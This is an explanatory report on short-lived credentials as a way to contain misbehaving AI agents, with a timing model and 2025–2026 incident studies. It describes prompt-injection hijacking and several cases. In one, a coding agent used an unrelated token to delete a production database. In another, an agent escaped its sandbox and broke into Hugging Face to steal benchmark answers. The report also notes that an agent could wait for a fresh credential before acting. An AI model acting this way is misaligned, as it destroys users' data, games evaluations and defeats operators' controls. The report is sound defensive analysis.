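# Short-lived authority as a way to contain misbehaving AI agents

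## What is short-lived authority, and what is it meant to contain?

Short-lived authority is the practice of giving a computer program permission to act for minutes or hours at a time instead of indefinitely. The program receives a credential, which is a secret or signed object, such as a key, token or certificate, that a service accepts as proof that its holder may act. Short-lived credentials are a long-established tool in computer security. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. Security agencies and cloud companies now recommend short-lived credentials for these agents because the permission of an agent that goes wrong would soon expire.

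How much protection short-lived authority gives depends partly on how two times compare. The authority window (T) is the time from a credential's issue to its expiry. The time to harm (h) is how long a misbehaving agent needs to complete a given harm, measured from its first wrong action. Protection also depends on whether the agent can get another credential when the first one ends.

### From login to tool call

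Suppose an employee asks an agent to read last month's invoices in the company's cloud storage and draft a list of payments. When she logs in, the company's identity system establishes who she is. The agent needs an identity too, and in practice it has several. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a page of security guidance from Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes four. The agent has its own entry in a directory, and it runs under a service identity, which is the role it uses to call cloud services. Each invocation carries a transaction identity, and when the agent acts for a person, the call also carries that person's identity. The guidance sets a different limit at each layer: the role has a broad ceiling, the transaction has tight constraints on one operation, and the employee's own permissions limit access to the resource she wants to reach.

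The agent's runtime (the software that hosts the model and executes its calls) asks an issuer for a credential to open the invoices. On AWS, the runtime assumes a role through a token service and can add a session policy to narrow the role's permissions to what the task needs. The service returns a temporary credential that links an identity, a scope (the actions and resources the credential permits) and an expiry time. Many other systems use a JSON Web Token, a short signed text that contains all three.

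The model then produces a request to read the invoice folder, and the runtime sends it to the storage service with the credential attached. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this tool call as the moment when security succeeds or fails, because it turns a plan inside the model into an effect outside it. The service first authenticates the request by checking that the credential is genuine and has not expired. It then authorizes the request by deciding whether the credential's scope covers this action on this folder. A request can pass the first check and still fail the second. Neither check considers the agent's reason for asking, so an agent that means to leak the invoices can send the same request as one that means to summarise them, and get the same files. Surapani and colleagues want the decision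 to also consider where the instruction behind a request came from, but an ordinary token doesn't carry that information.

Once the credential expires, the service refuses the next request. If the work is unfinished, the runtime requests a new credential from the issuer. This works only if the service checks the credential on every call, and some systems do not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns of designs that evaluate an agent's entitlements only once, at startup, because an intruder can exploit a stale "allow" decision. It gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that keeps relying on cached decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and so reaches account functions that should have required a check at each request.

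### Expiry, renewal, rotation and revocation

Expiry is the automatic end of a credential at a time the issuer set in advance. Its advantage is that it works even if nobody detects the theft or misbehaviour. Renewal extends an agent's authority by issuing it a new credential when the old one expires. If renewal is automatic and unconditional, a series of short-lived credentials can be equivalent to a single long-lived one.

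Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, on a schedule or after an incident, and then disabling the old one. It differs from renewal, which happens because a credential is about to expire. Rotation matters most for secrets that don't expire on their own, such as passwords and many API keys (the fixed strings programs use to identify themselves to a service).

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. A person or monitoring system has to decide to revoke it, and then the decision has to reach every service that accepts the credential. The revocation lag is the time between the order and the last service's refusal. Signed tokens tend to lengthen this lag because a service can verify them without checking with the issuer that they are still valid. Short expiry then partly substitutes for revocation, because it limits how long a service can keep accepting a token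 that the issuer has already cancelled.

A moving-target defense keeps changing the layout, addresses or platform of the system around a credential so that an attacker's knowledge of the system goes out of date. Rotation does the same to an attacker's knowledge of a secret. Neither changes what a legitimate holder is allowed to do with its current access, which is a problem with agents in a way that it mostly was not with ordinary software.

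### Three threats under one time limit

The oldest reason for short lifetimes is theft. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, points out that agents carry such tokens across networks and tools, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An outsider who copies one can use it from another machine without touching the agent. Expiry works well against a thief who has copied only the short-lived token. When it expires, he cannot get a new one from the issuer, because renewal requires something he lacks, such as the runtime's role or a private key that never left the agent's server. If he also took the long-lived secret that the agent uses to obtain its tokens, he can renew them just as the agent can.

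Proof of possession is a stronger defense than short expiry against a thief who has only the token. It requires the user of a token to prove control of a private key as well, so a stolen copy is useless from the start and expiry is a backup. NIST recommends proof of possession for agents and judges that it can mitigate many cases of token theft.

An agent is hijacked when an outsider steers it while it runs, most often through indirect prompt injection. As Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, the attacker puts malicious instructions into a web page or document that the agent retrieves during its work, and the model may follow them. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent and never sees the credential. Surapani and colleagues classify this as an authorization failure, in which untrusted content acts with the human user's authority.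 It is a form of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the necessary rights tricks a trusted program into using its own.

When a hijacked agent's credential expires, its runtime requests another from the same issuer using the same key. Requiring proof of possession doesn't prevent this, because the agent does possess the key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent can pass that test too, because the attacker has changed the model's input text, not the program.

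The last threat is a misaligned agent, which pursues something its operators do not want even though no outsider has interfered with it. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. It also warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their intentions. Kim and colleagues classify adversaries as external, user-level or internal according to their access to the agent, a scheme with no natural place for an agent that misbehaves when nobody is attacking it.

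A misaligned agent's renewal request looks the same to the issuer as a legitimate agent's. Misalignment is worse than hijacking in one respect, because a bad disposition in the model itself returns with every new session. A hijacking may end when the session closes and the planted text leaves the model's context, unless the attacker has managed to store it in the agent's memory. Short sessions might therefore interrupt some hijackings, whether or not the credential expires, but a misaligned agent would resume misbehaving in the next session. In both cases, expiry sends the agent back to the issuer at intervals, which contains the agent only if the issuer has some way to detect that it should refuse renewal.

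### Who recommends short lifetimes, and for what reasons

The broadest official endorsement is the joint guidance announced on May 1, 2026 by CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies that co-wrote it. Under its prerequisites, organisations should replace long-lived fixed secrets with temporary credentials that expire when the job ends. They should also limit entitlements to the time a task needs and revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. High-impact actions call for just-in-time credentials, granted only when needed, and an agent should not start an unapproved delegation to another agent without an explicit expiry timer.

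This advice ties a credential's lifetime to the length of the job rather than to a fixed number of minutes. A credential for a two-minute job would expire sooner than under most fixed time limits, but one for an overnight job could last all night. The guidance discusses credentials in terms of theft, because attackers can steal keys that organisations keep static, share among agents or protect badly. It covers misaligned goals separately, and the measures that address them most directly are adversarial testing, monitoring for drift in the agent's goals and human approval of high-impact actions.

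AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for all credentials that an agent receives, but doesn't explain how it chose that range. It says short sessions reduce exposure if a credential leaks. It also says that its measures together limit the reach of any "compromised or misprompted call". Those measures include narrow roles, permission ceilings that hold even if someone alters the agent's policy, and restrictions on which networks a request may come from. Most of the protection against a misprompted call comes from these limits on scope, because the call takes only seconds and can easily finish within a 15-minute session.

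OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its rankings of software risks, included identity and privilege abuse in its December 2025 top ten for agentic applications. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes the list's remedy as "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task". For tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively, Descope quotes stricter advice, that credentials should expire immediately after use. For the hijacking of an agent's goals, Descope's excerpt includes least privilege and human approval but no time limit. OWASP also maintains a list for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its first entry covers long-lived tokens, along with hard-coded credentials and secrets left in a model's memory.

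NIST is at an earlier stage. It began work on the subject in February 2026 with a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. More than 600 formal responses followed, according to Galluzzo (2026), whose later post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, draws on them. Galluzzo notes that the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens lay behind many serious incidents before anyone deployed agents, and that developers who run short-lived agents often fail to give them equally short-lived credentials. Galluzzo also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more privileges by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any longer. A time limit on the agent's own token does not restrict privileges gained this way.

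### Token lifetimes when agents talk to agents

Recommendations are not binding, so it matters what the protocols require. In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets one agent hand tasks to another, possibly at a different company. It relies on OAuth 2.0, the common web framework for delegating access by token. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that A2A does not impose strict expiry on tokens for sensitive operations, so an attacker can store a leaked token and use it later. The paper's criteria for rating risk list missing token expiry as an example of a critical design flaw.

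Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, reach the same conclusion and say that A2A tokens are sometimes valid for hours, but they also list short-lived tokens among A2A's mechanisms. Both statements can be true if A2A permits short lifetimes and leaves the choice to whoever deploys it. An operator could then issue 15-minute tokens but would not have to. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it appears, because both took their account of A2A from published literature rather than from tests, and the literature that Anbiaee and colleagues used includes earlier work by Louck's group. Neither paper measured how long tokens last in running A2A systems.

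Louck and colleagues compared A2A with two other protocols. CORAL, which combines agent messaging with blockchain payments, issues tokens that last 24 hours by default, 24 to 96 times as long as AWS advises. Some of its session identifiers for ordinary messages may stay valid past their timeouts unless someone revokes them by hand. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a lighter standard from the Linux Foundation, recommends short-lived tokens but makes enforcement optional, partly to stay compatible with older systems.

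Louck and colleagues argue for short-lived tokens as a defense against theft. In their example, someone intercepts a travel agent's token on public Wi-Fi and uses it days later to alter a flight or insert a payment. A one-hour expiry would prevent this. Their threat model also includes prompt injection and rogue agents, though not full compromise of the language model, but their case for short lifetimes concerns tokens stolen from the agent they were meant for.

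## How much can an agent do before its credential expires?

A one-hour token is useless to a thief who waits days before trying it, but an agent that misbehaves while holding the token can use it immediately. The benefit of a shorter authority window can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Incidents from the spring and summer of 2026 suggest that real harms take anywhere from seconds to days.

### The window model

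Suppose an issuer gives an agent a credential that lasts for a time T, and nobody renews it. At some moment in that window the agent begins to misbehave, and every moment is equally likely. To complete the harm it needs a valid credential for a further time h. It succeeds unless it begins in the last stretch of the window, when less than h remains. That stretch is a fraction h/T of the window, so the probability of success is

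P = max(0, 1 − h/T).

The maximum covers harms that take longer than the whole window, which have no chance of success.

An agent with a 60-minute credential succeeds at a harm that needs nine seconds with probability 1 − 9/3,600, or 99.75%. Cutting the window to 15 minutes, the shortest session in AWS's recommended range, lowers that to 99%. The operator issues four times as many credentials to stop one more attempt in every 133. For a harm that needs six minutes, the same cut lowers the probability from 90% to 60%, and a five-minute window lowers it to zero.

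An operator can also choose an acceptable risk, P, and calculate the window from it: T = h/(1 − P). To limit the agent to a 50% chance of completing the harm before its credential expires, the window must be twice the time the harm takes. That is 12 minutes for the six-minute harm, which is practical. For the nine-second harm it is 18 seconds, so an agent working for an hour would need 200 credentials.

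Even these figures overstate how much expiry helps when the harm is fast. Once a service accepts a request, it carries it out even if the credential expires in the meantime. So h only runs until the last request that needs authority, and a harm that takes one request has an h close to zero, even if the deletion it triggers takes nine seconds or nine minutes.

The assumption of a random start is a bigger weakness in the model. It fits cases where something outside the agent sets the timing, such as a planted instruction that the agent reads midway through a job. But an agent that can wait for a fresh credential can use the whole window, so it succeeds whenever h is at most T. If the harm takes six minutes, cutting the window from 60 minutes to 15 leaves such an agent's probability of success at 100%. The probability drops to zero only when the window is shorter than six minutes.

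An agent doesn't need much cunning to act while its credential is new. If the issuer ties each credential to a job, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise, an agent that goes wrong in its first few steps has nearly all of the credential's lifetime left. A misaligned agent could also wait on purpose for a new credential. It might read the expiry time, which is usually unencrypted in a JSON Web Token, or act soon after its runtime fetches a new token.

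### Single calls, running losses and footholds

In the model, harm either happens or does not. That fits a deletion, a payment or an email to the wrong person, where one accepted request does all the damage. The length of the window hardly matters for these harms, as long as the agent has a valid credential when it acts.

Other harms grow with time, and expiry limits these much more than it limits the harm from a single call. An agent might copy customer records one after another, or run up a bill on rented computers. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found criminals watching the code-hosting site GitHub for exposed AWS keys and using them to run up such bills by mining cryptocurrency. If misuse starts at a random moment, the time left on the credential averages half its lifetime, or T/2, and a loss that grows at a steady rate is on average proportional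 to that. Cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 15 therefore reduces the average loss from 30 minutes' worth to seven and a half. An agent that waits for a fresh credential gets the full 60 or 15 minutes, so the cut still removes three-quarters of the loss.

Shortening the window T helps more still if the agent needs preparation time s to explore the system before it can do damage. The average time left for doing damage is then (T − s)²/2T, provided s is less than T. With six minutes of preparation, a 60-minute window leaves 24.3 minutes of copying on average and a 15-minute window leaves 2.7, so making the window four times shorter reduces the loss by a factor of nine. But an agent that knows where the most valuable records are and takes them first will do most of its damage early, and a shorter window will then prevent less of the loss than these averages suggest.

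People may also notice a loss and stop it by revoking the credential before it expires. Cutting the credential's lifetime from one hour to 15 minutes therefore helps little if a team reliably detects losses and revokes credentials within ten minutes, but it helps a great deal if nobody is monitoring the agent, such as over a weekend.

An agent can also use its window to gain a foothold, meaning access that no longer depends on the original credential. It could create an account, install a program that keeps running, or collect other people's secrets. The relevant h is then only the time needed to set this up, and the damage that follows has no fixed relation to T. An operator who instead uses the time needed for the final harm will underestimate the risk.

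### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for running car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane (2026), reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and that "It took 9 seconds."

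The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system that is supposed to be separate from production. According to an account on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to a customer's site, but it could also delete any volume, including those in production. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and it kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the deletion destroyed those too.

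Crane then asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote out the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation is right. It does indicate that the rules were available to the model in some form and did not stop the call.

PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup and lost the reservations and customer signups that rental companies needed for their weekend business, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that getting the business running again took 30 hours, 12,000 times as long as the deletion, and that at that point the company expected a full reconstruction of the data to take weeks. Railway's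 chief executive joined the public discussion of Crane's post and helped restore data within an hour. Railway was able to recover the lost records because it had off-site disaster backups that the agent's call could not reach.

If the leftover token had expired an hour after its creation, and the agent had found it later than that, Railway would have refused the call. The window model does not capture this protection because it assumes that the agent has a valid credential when it begins to misbehave, whereas a credential found in an old file may well have expired.

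A small change to the model accounts for leftover tokens. Suppose a token with lifetime T sits in a file for a period D, and an agent finds it at a random moment in that period. The agent succeeds only if the token has at least h left, so the probability is (T − h)/D. Let D be 90 days and h nine seconds. If the token never expires, the agent is almost certain to succeed. A one-day token gives it a 1.1% chance, a one-hour token about 1 in 2,200, and a 15-minute token about 1 in 8,700. Moving from no expiry to one day removes nearly 99% of the risk, so an operator worried about leftover tokens doesn't need to debate whether they should last minutes or hours.

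These figures are irrelevant for an agent that receives its credential from an issuer. If PocketOS had handed the agent a new 15-minute token with the same broad authority, the deletion would have gone through before the token expired. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, however new it was. Expiry might also have moved the problem to another credential. If the company changed its domains regularly, some program or person would have needed a login or master key to obtain new tokens, and the agent could have found that in another file. The case is therefore good evidence for putting expiry times on tokens that people create for one purpose and forget, but it doesn't support the idea that a short limit restrains an agent during its own session.

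### TanStack: 84 releases in six minutes

The TanStack attack of May 2026 succeeded against a system that had already replaced credentials like PocketOS's leftover token, as security guidance recommends. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries that programmers use to build websites. It distributes them through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to *Postmortem*, the project's own account (Linsley, 2026), an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May.

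TanStack's automated builds run on a GitHub service that can give a running job a signed, short-lived token establishing which project the job belongs to. npm accepts this token as grounds for letting the job publish, so the maintainers don't have to keep a permanent publishing password. The attacker took one of these tokens from a running job and used it before it expired. As Linsley notes, the attacker stole no npm tokens. The attack succeeded even though there was no long-lived publishing secret to steal.

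For an attack that needs six minutes, the window model gave a 90% chance of success with a 60-minute credential, 60% with a 15-minute one and none with a five-minute one. Even so, a five-minute limit might not have saved TanStack, because the six minutes there separate two bursts of publishing. GitLab's advisory database records that every affected package received exactly two malicious versions, a few minutes apart. The project's notice, which Backlist's *Supply-chain compromise hits 42 TanStack npm packages* (2026) reproduces, gives the times as approximately 19:20 and 19:26. The first burst alone published a malicious version of all 42 packages. A five-minute token issued just before it might have blocked the second burst, but not if that burst used a new token from another build job.

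The first serious harm therefore came in well under six minutes. People reacted more slowly. Linsley credits a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, outside the project, with publicly detecting the malicious versions within 20 minutes. That is quick for such an attack, but the publishing had ended about a quarter of an hour earlier, so revoking the token then would have achieved nothing.

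The releases also gave the attackers further access, because they carried malware that stole credentials from the computers and build systems that installed them, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* relays OpenAI's disclosure that the attack reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from some internal code repositories, though OpenAI found no evidence that customer data had been compromised. In September, four months after the attack, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported a further loss at CrowdSec, a security company, where someone had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories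 from a former employee's account.

A short lifetime on the first credential in a chain does little to limit the damage if the later ones last for months. The publishing token had expired long before this later damage, which depended instead on the lifetimes of the credentials that the malware collected from other people's machines. If the CrowdSec token outlived the employee's time at the company, it was a forgotten credential like the one at PocketOS, and an expiry date could have made it useless.

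Linsley describes an outside attacker, not an AI agent, so the incident shows how fast a determined person with prepared software can work. It is still a fair guide to agents, because publishing the same change to 42 packages takes a short script that an ordinary coding agent can write and run.

### Hugging Face: four and a half days

An incident in July 2026 lasted much longer, and the agent misbehaved without an outsider steering it. OpenAI was testing how well a combination of its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called ExploitGym. For the test, OpenAI had switched off its production safety classifiers and made the models less inclined to refuse. The agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with very limited network access, but it broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models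 and datasets for the public.

Hugging Face published its forensic account as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Its investigators believe the agent was trying to cheat. It had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and went to steal them instead of solving the problems. OpenAI wanted to see exploits only inside the sandbox and against the test problems, so the intrusion counts as misaligned behaviour. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach cautions against inferring a "rogue AI" from the number of actions alone, and separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed.

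The agent first got out of its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the software that gave the sandbox its limited network access. It then took over a code-running service that another company's customer had left open to the internet, and used this as a base. From there it exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to get the processing machine's secrets and tokens and then to run its own code on that machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had publicly identified the agent as OpenAI's, describes how the intruder then gathered cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend.

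The actions that the investigators recovered span just under four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. About two and a half of those days were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to the timeline excerpts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The Hugging Face replay page that accompanies the timeline lists 17,613 recovered actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. That average is only a rough guide, because the pace was uneven, with a spike on the third day, and the agent worked through many sandboxes. At that rate, an agent could take about 40 actions before a 15-minute credential expired and about 160 before a one-hour credential did, though at PocketOS a single action did the damage.

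The incident's four and a half days measure the whole campaign, and the agent did not depend on one credential for all of it. It used one weakness or credential to reach the next. Expiry interferes with such a chain only if the agent is still relying on a particular credential when it runs out and cannot get another. In the window model, h should therefore be the time from acquiring one credential to obtaining the next useful thing with it, which may be minutes even when the campaign lasts for days. Using the length of the whole campaign as h would wrongly put the agent's chance of success within a one-hour window at zero.

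The agent also spent much of the time searching. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, and the agent tried many routes before it found one that worked. Search time counts towards h on a first attempt, but an agent that already knew the route could follow it much faster. Four and a half days is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

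It also doesn't measure how soon the agent could have destroyed something. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account, as saying that every destructive cloud call the agent made was a dry run, which asks the service to simulate an action without performing it. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the benchmark's solutions. An agent that wanted to cause damage could have sent the same calls without the dry-run setting, and wherever its credentials permitted the action, one request would have done the harm. The damage was small largely because of the agent's goal, and the time limits on its credentials had little to do with it.

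Even so, Hugging Face lists long-lived credentials among the weaknesses the agent exploited, along with overly broad access, and includes short-lived credentials among its priorities for defense. This makes sense because the agent often went back to earlier leads, and a stolen key that had expired by then would have been useless. In an extreme case, where all the agent's access depended on a single one-hour credential that it could not replace, it would have had half an hour inside on average instead of about 60 hours, a 120-fold reduction. The real reduction would have been smaller, perhaps much smaller, because an agent running code on a machine can usually read any new token the machine receives. Short lifetimes would still have forced the agent to keep stealing tokens and made its activity easier to spot, but nobody has measured how much that would have slowed it.

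The agent worked in short-lived computing environments that each started from scratch, and it rebuilt its tools and recovered its communication channels every time. The time limit on these environments repeatedly interrupted the agent but did not end the campaign, which is a reason not to expect too much from short-lived authority.

Expiry works without anyone watching, which is a better reason for it than any comparison with the agent's speed. In this incident, Hugging Face cut the agent off on the fifth day. Its listed remedies include better alerting, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not happened over the weekend of the intrusion. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's first public disclosure on 16 July, three days after the attack had ended.

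Agent-led intrusions can also move much faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* summarises a case that Sysdig, a cloud-security company, recorded on 10 May 2026. An attacker broke into a publicly reachable programming notebook, and an AI agent appears to have run the rest of the operation. In under an hour, it took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to fetch a private login key from the victim's store of secrets, and copied a database. A newly issued one-hour credential would have lasted through the whole sequence. A 15-minute credential would have helped only if the agent had needed more than 15 minutes to get the login key. After that, the agent was using the key instead of the cloud credentials, and keys of that type usually have no expiry date.

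### How quickly strangers use a leaked secret

An outsider who has to find a credential before misusing it faces a delay that an agent holding its own credential does not. Researchers measure this delay by leaving working keys in public places and logging the first use. Individuals and security companies, which have products to sell, run most of these tests, and they tend to report the fastest case rather than the typical one.

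Cybenari ran the widest comparison, which ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports. Someone used a key planted in a package on npm, the JavaScript registry, in under 60 seconds. The fastest use took 119 seconds on PyPI, the Python registry, and 127 seconds on GitHub. Keys elsewhere went unused for longer: 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin, 47 hours on a web server and 6.9 days on DockerHub, a library of ready-made software images. The differences probably reflect where automated scanners look. Programs can watch the steady stream of new material on registries and GitHub, but nobody announces a new file on an obscure web server.

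Other tests also found that attackers can start using exposed AWS keys within about a minute. In an older Comparitech experiment, *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, attackers took one minute to find and start abusing a key that gave full access to Amazon's rented computers. An individual's study on longform.social recorded less than 50 seconds between a key's exposure and the first authenticated call to AWS.

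Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) has a more careful design and found a longer delay. Its testers put a live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made 15 repositories public for each of five fixed periods, ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. Nobody noticed any repository for about the first six minutes after it became public. Scanners may find a change in a repository's visibility harder to spot than newly uploaded code, which could explain why the delay was longer than Comparitech's one minute.

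The first use of a leaked key is not always abuse, because security firms test leaked keys too, sometimes to warn the owner. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run monitoring service, posted AWS keys on GitHub, alerts began within minutes and soon became overwhelming, but nearly all the attempts came from one company. Keys the same contributor left elsewhere went untested for days. In some of these tests, the short delays are therefore a lower limit on the time to real harm, though Comparitech's attackers and the cryptocurrency miners that Unit 42 found were plainly malicious.

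In the window model, if a token with lifetime T leaks at a random moment in its life, a thief who finds it after a delay d and needs a further time h to do harm succeeds with probability 1 − (d + h)/T, or zero if d + h exceeds T. The table applies this formula to the measured delays, with h set to nine seconds, as at PocketOS. The keys in the tests were long-lived, so the percentages assume that scanners would find short-lived tokens just as fast.

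| Where the token leaks | Delay before first use | 60-minute token | 15-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm package (ThreatDown) | 60 seconds | 98% | 92% | 77% |
| GitHub (ThreatDown) | 127 seconds | 96% | 85% | 55% |
| GitHub repository made public (Codatus) | 6 minutes | 90% | 59% | 0% |
| Pastebin (ThreatDown) | 50 minutes | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Web server (ThreatDown) | 47 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

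In the places that scanners watch most closely, a thief still has a better than even chance of using a credential before a 15-minute limit expires, and a five-minute limit does not reliably stop the fastest thieves. The delays for npm, GitHub uploads, Pastebin and the web server are the fastest recorded, so the average thief would do worse than the table indicates. On slower channels, the credential would expire before a thief tried it. For example, a one-hour token accidentally packed into a DockerHub image would expire nearly a week before the first stranger in Cybenari's test tried the key.

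## Where has expiry been shown to limit harm?

Many leaked credentials have no expiry date, and the best argument for adding one is the evidence of how long they keep working after they leak.

### Secrets that nobody cancels

GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, and it scans the code that programmers publish on GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the results of retesting the secrets that the company had found in 2022 and confirmed as working. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later.

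Only about one in twelve of the secrets that had lasted until 2025 stopped working during that year. At that rate, half of the rest would still work in 2033. GitGuardian also found that 66% of the secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Owners seem to deal with about a quarter of leaks fairly soon and very few after that. Warnings don't help much. GitGuardian's *Zombie Leaks* describes an older check in which the company alerted owners and found that over 91% of the secrets still worked five days later. Many owners deleted the repository or made it private but left the secret active, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

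GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and it doesn't say how many secrets it retested. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's measurement of leaked secrets is "not a census", because the result depends on which secrets the vendor's software can detect and check. The paper cites academic work by Meli and colleagues, who also found that many secrets in public GitHub repositories still worked long after being published.

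A larger independent measurement supports the same conclusion. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys that developers had accidentally left in the pages. They found 1,748 that worked, including one belonging to a bank of global importance. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and some for at least five years. That average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because the search could only find keys that nobody had cancelled yet.

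The owners' response to the researchers' warnings is better evidence. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by half, but owners had revoked only 26% of the 1,175 keys that the researchers could still test. After 172 days, 660 of the 1,175, or 56%, still worked.

Owners hesitate to revoke keys because they don't know what will break. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes GitGuardian's products, describes security engineers who can see that a key is dangerous but not which services depend on it. They leave the key alone because an outage looks more likely than an attack. Old keys can be a risk even at large technology companies. In 2023, intruders used a Microsoft signing key that dated from 2016.

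Expiry takes this decision away from the owner. If every secret in GitGuardian's 2022 set had carried a 90-day limit, the last of them would have stopped working by the end of March 2023. Owners still have to do the work they avoid, but they do it when they set the system up, because a program whose key expires every 90 days needs a reliable way to get the next one.

That automatic supply of keys can also repeat the leak, so expiry works best when a secret leaks once and the owner then forgets about it. In Demir and colleagues' study, 62% of the exposures in JavaScript files were in bundles, which build software assembles automatically from a project's code and settings. If such a process copies the current key into a public page, it will copy the next one too. The researchers saw signs of something similar when the number of keys visible on the sites rose from 706 to 1,019 between day 14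 and day 172. They attribute the rise mainly to owners accidentally exposing keys again.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen in spring, used in August

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let Drift read and write customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used system for managing sales and support. According to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. They used the tokens against hundreds of companies between 8 and 18 August. If they took the tokens during that March to June period, even the newest was about six weeks old when the attacks began, so a 30-day limit that the thieves could not extend would have prevented the whole campaign.

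One victim was Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies and published a timeline of the intrusion accurate to the second (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of record it held. The intruder first stole support-case data 21 hours later, spent much of 14 August studying the account, stayed away for about two days, and returned on 16 August to count the cases. The main theft began at 11:11 on 17 August, when a bulk export copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes.

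Based on these times, a short enough limit would have helped even if the credential had been brand new at the first login. In that case, a one-hour limit would have left the intruder with only a list of record types. A one-day or four-day limit would have allowed the first theft but not the bulk export, and a five-day limit would have allowed everything.

Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that the thieves also took refresh tokens, so these limits would have had to apply to those. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so that nobody has to log in again each time one expires. To shut out a thief who has a refresh token, that token must expire, and then someone at each customer has to approve the connection again.

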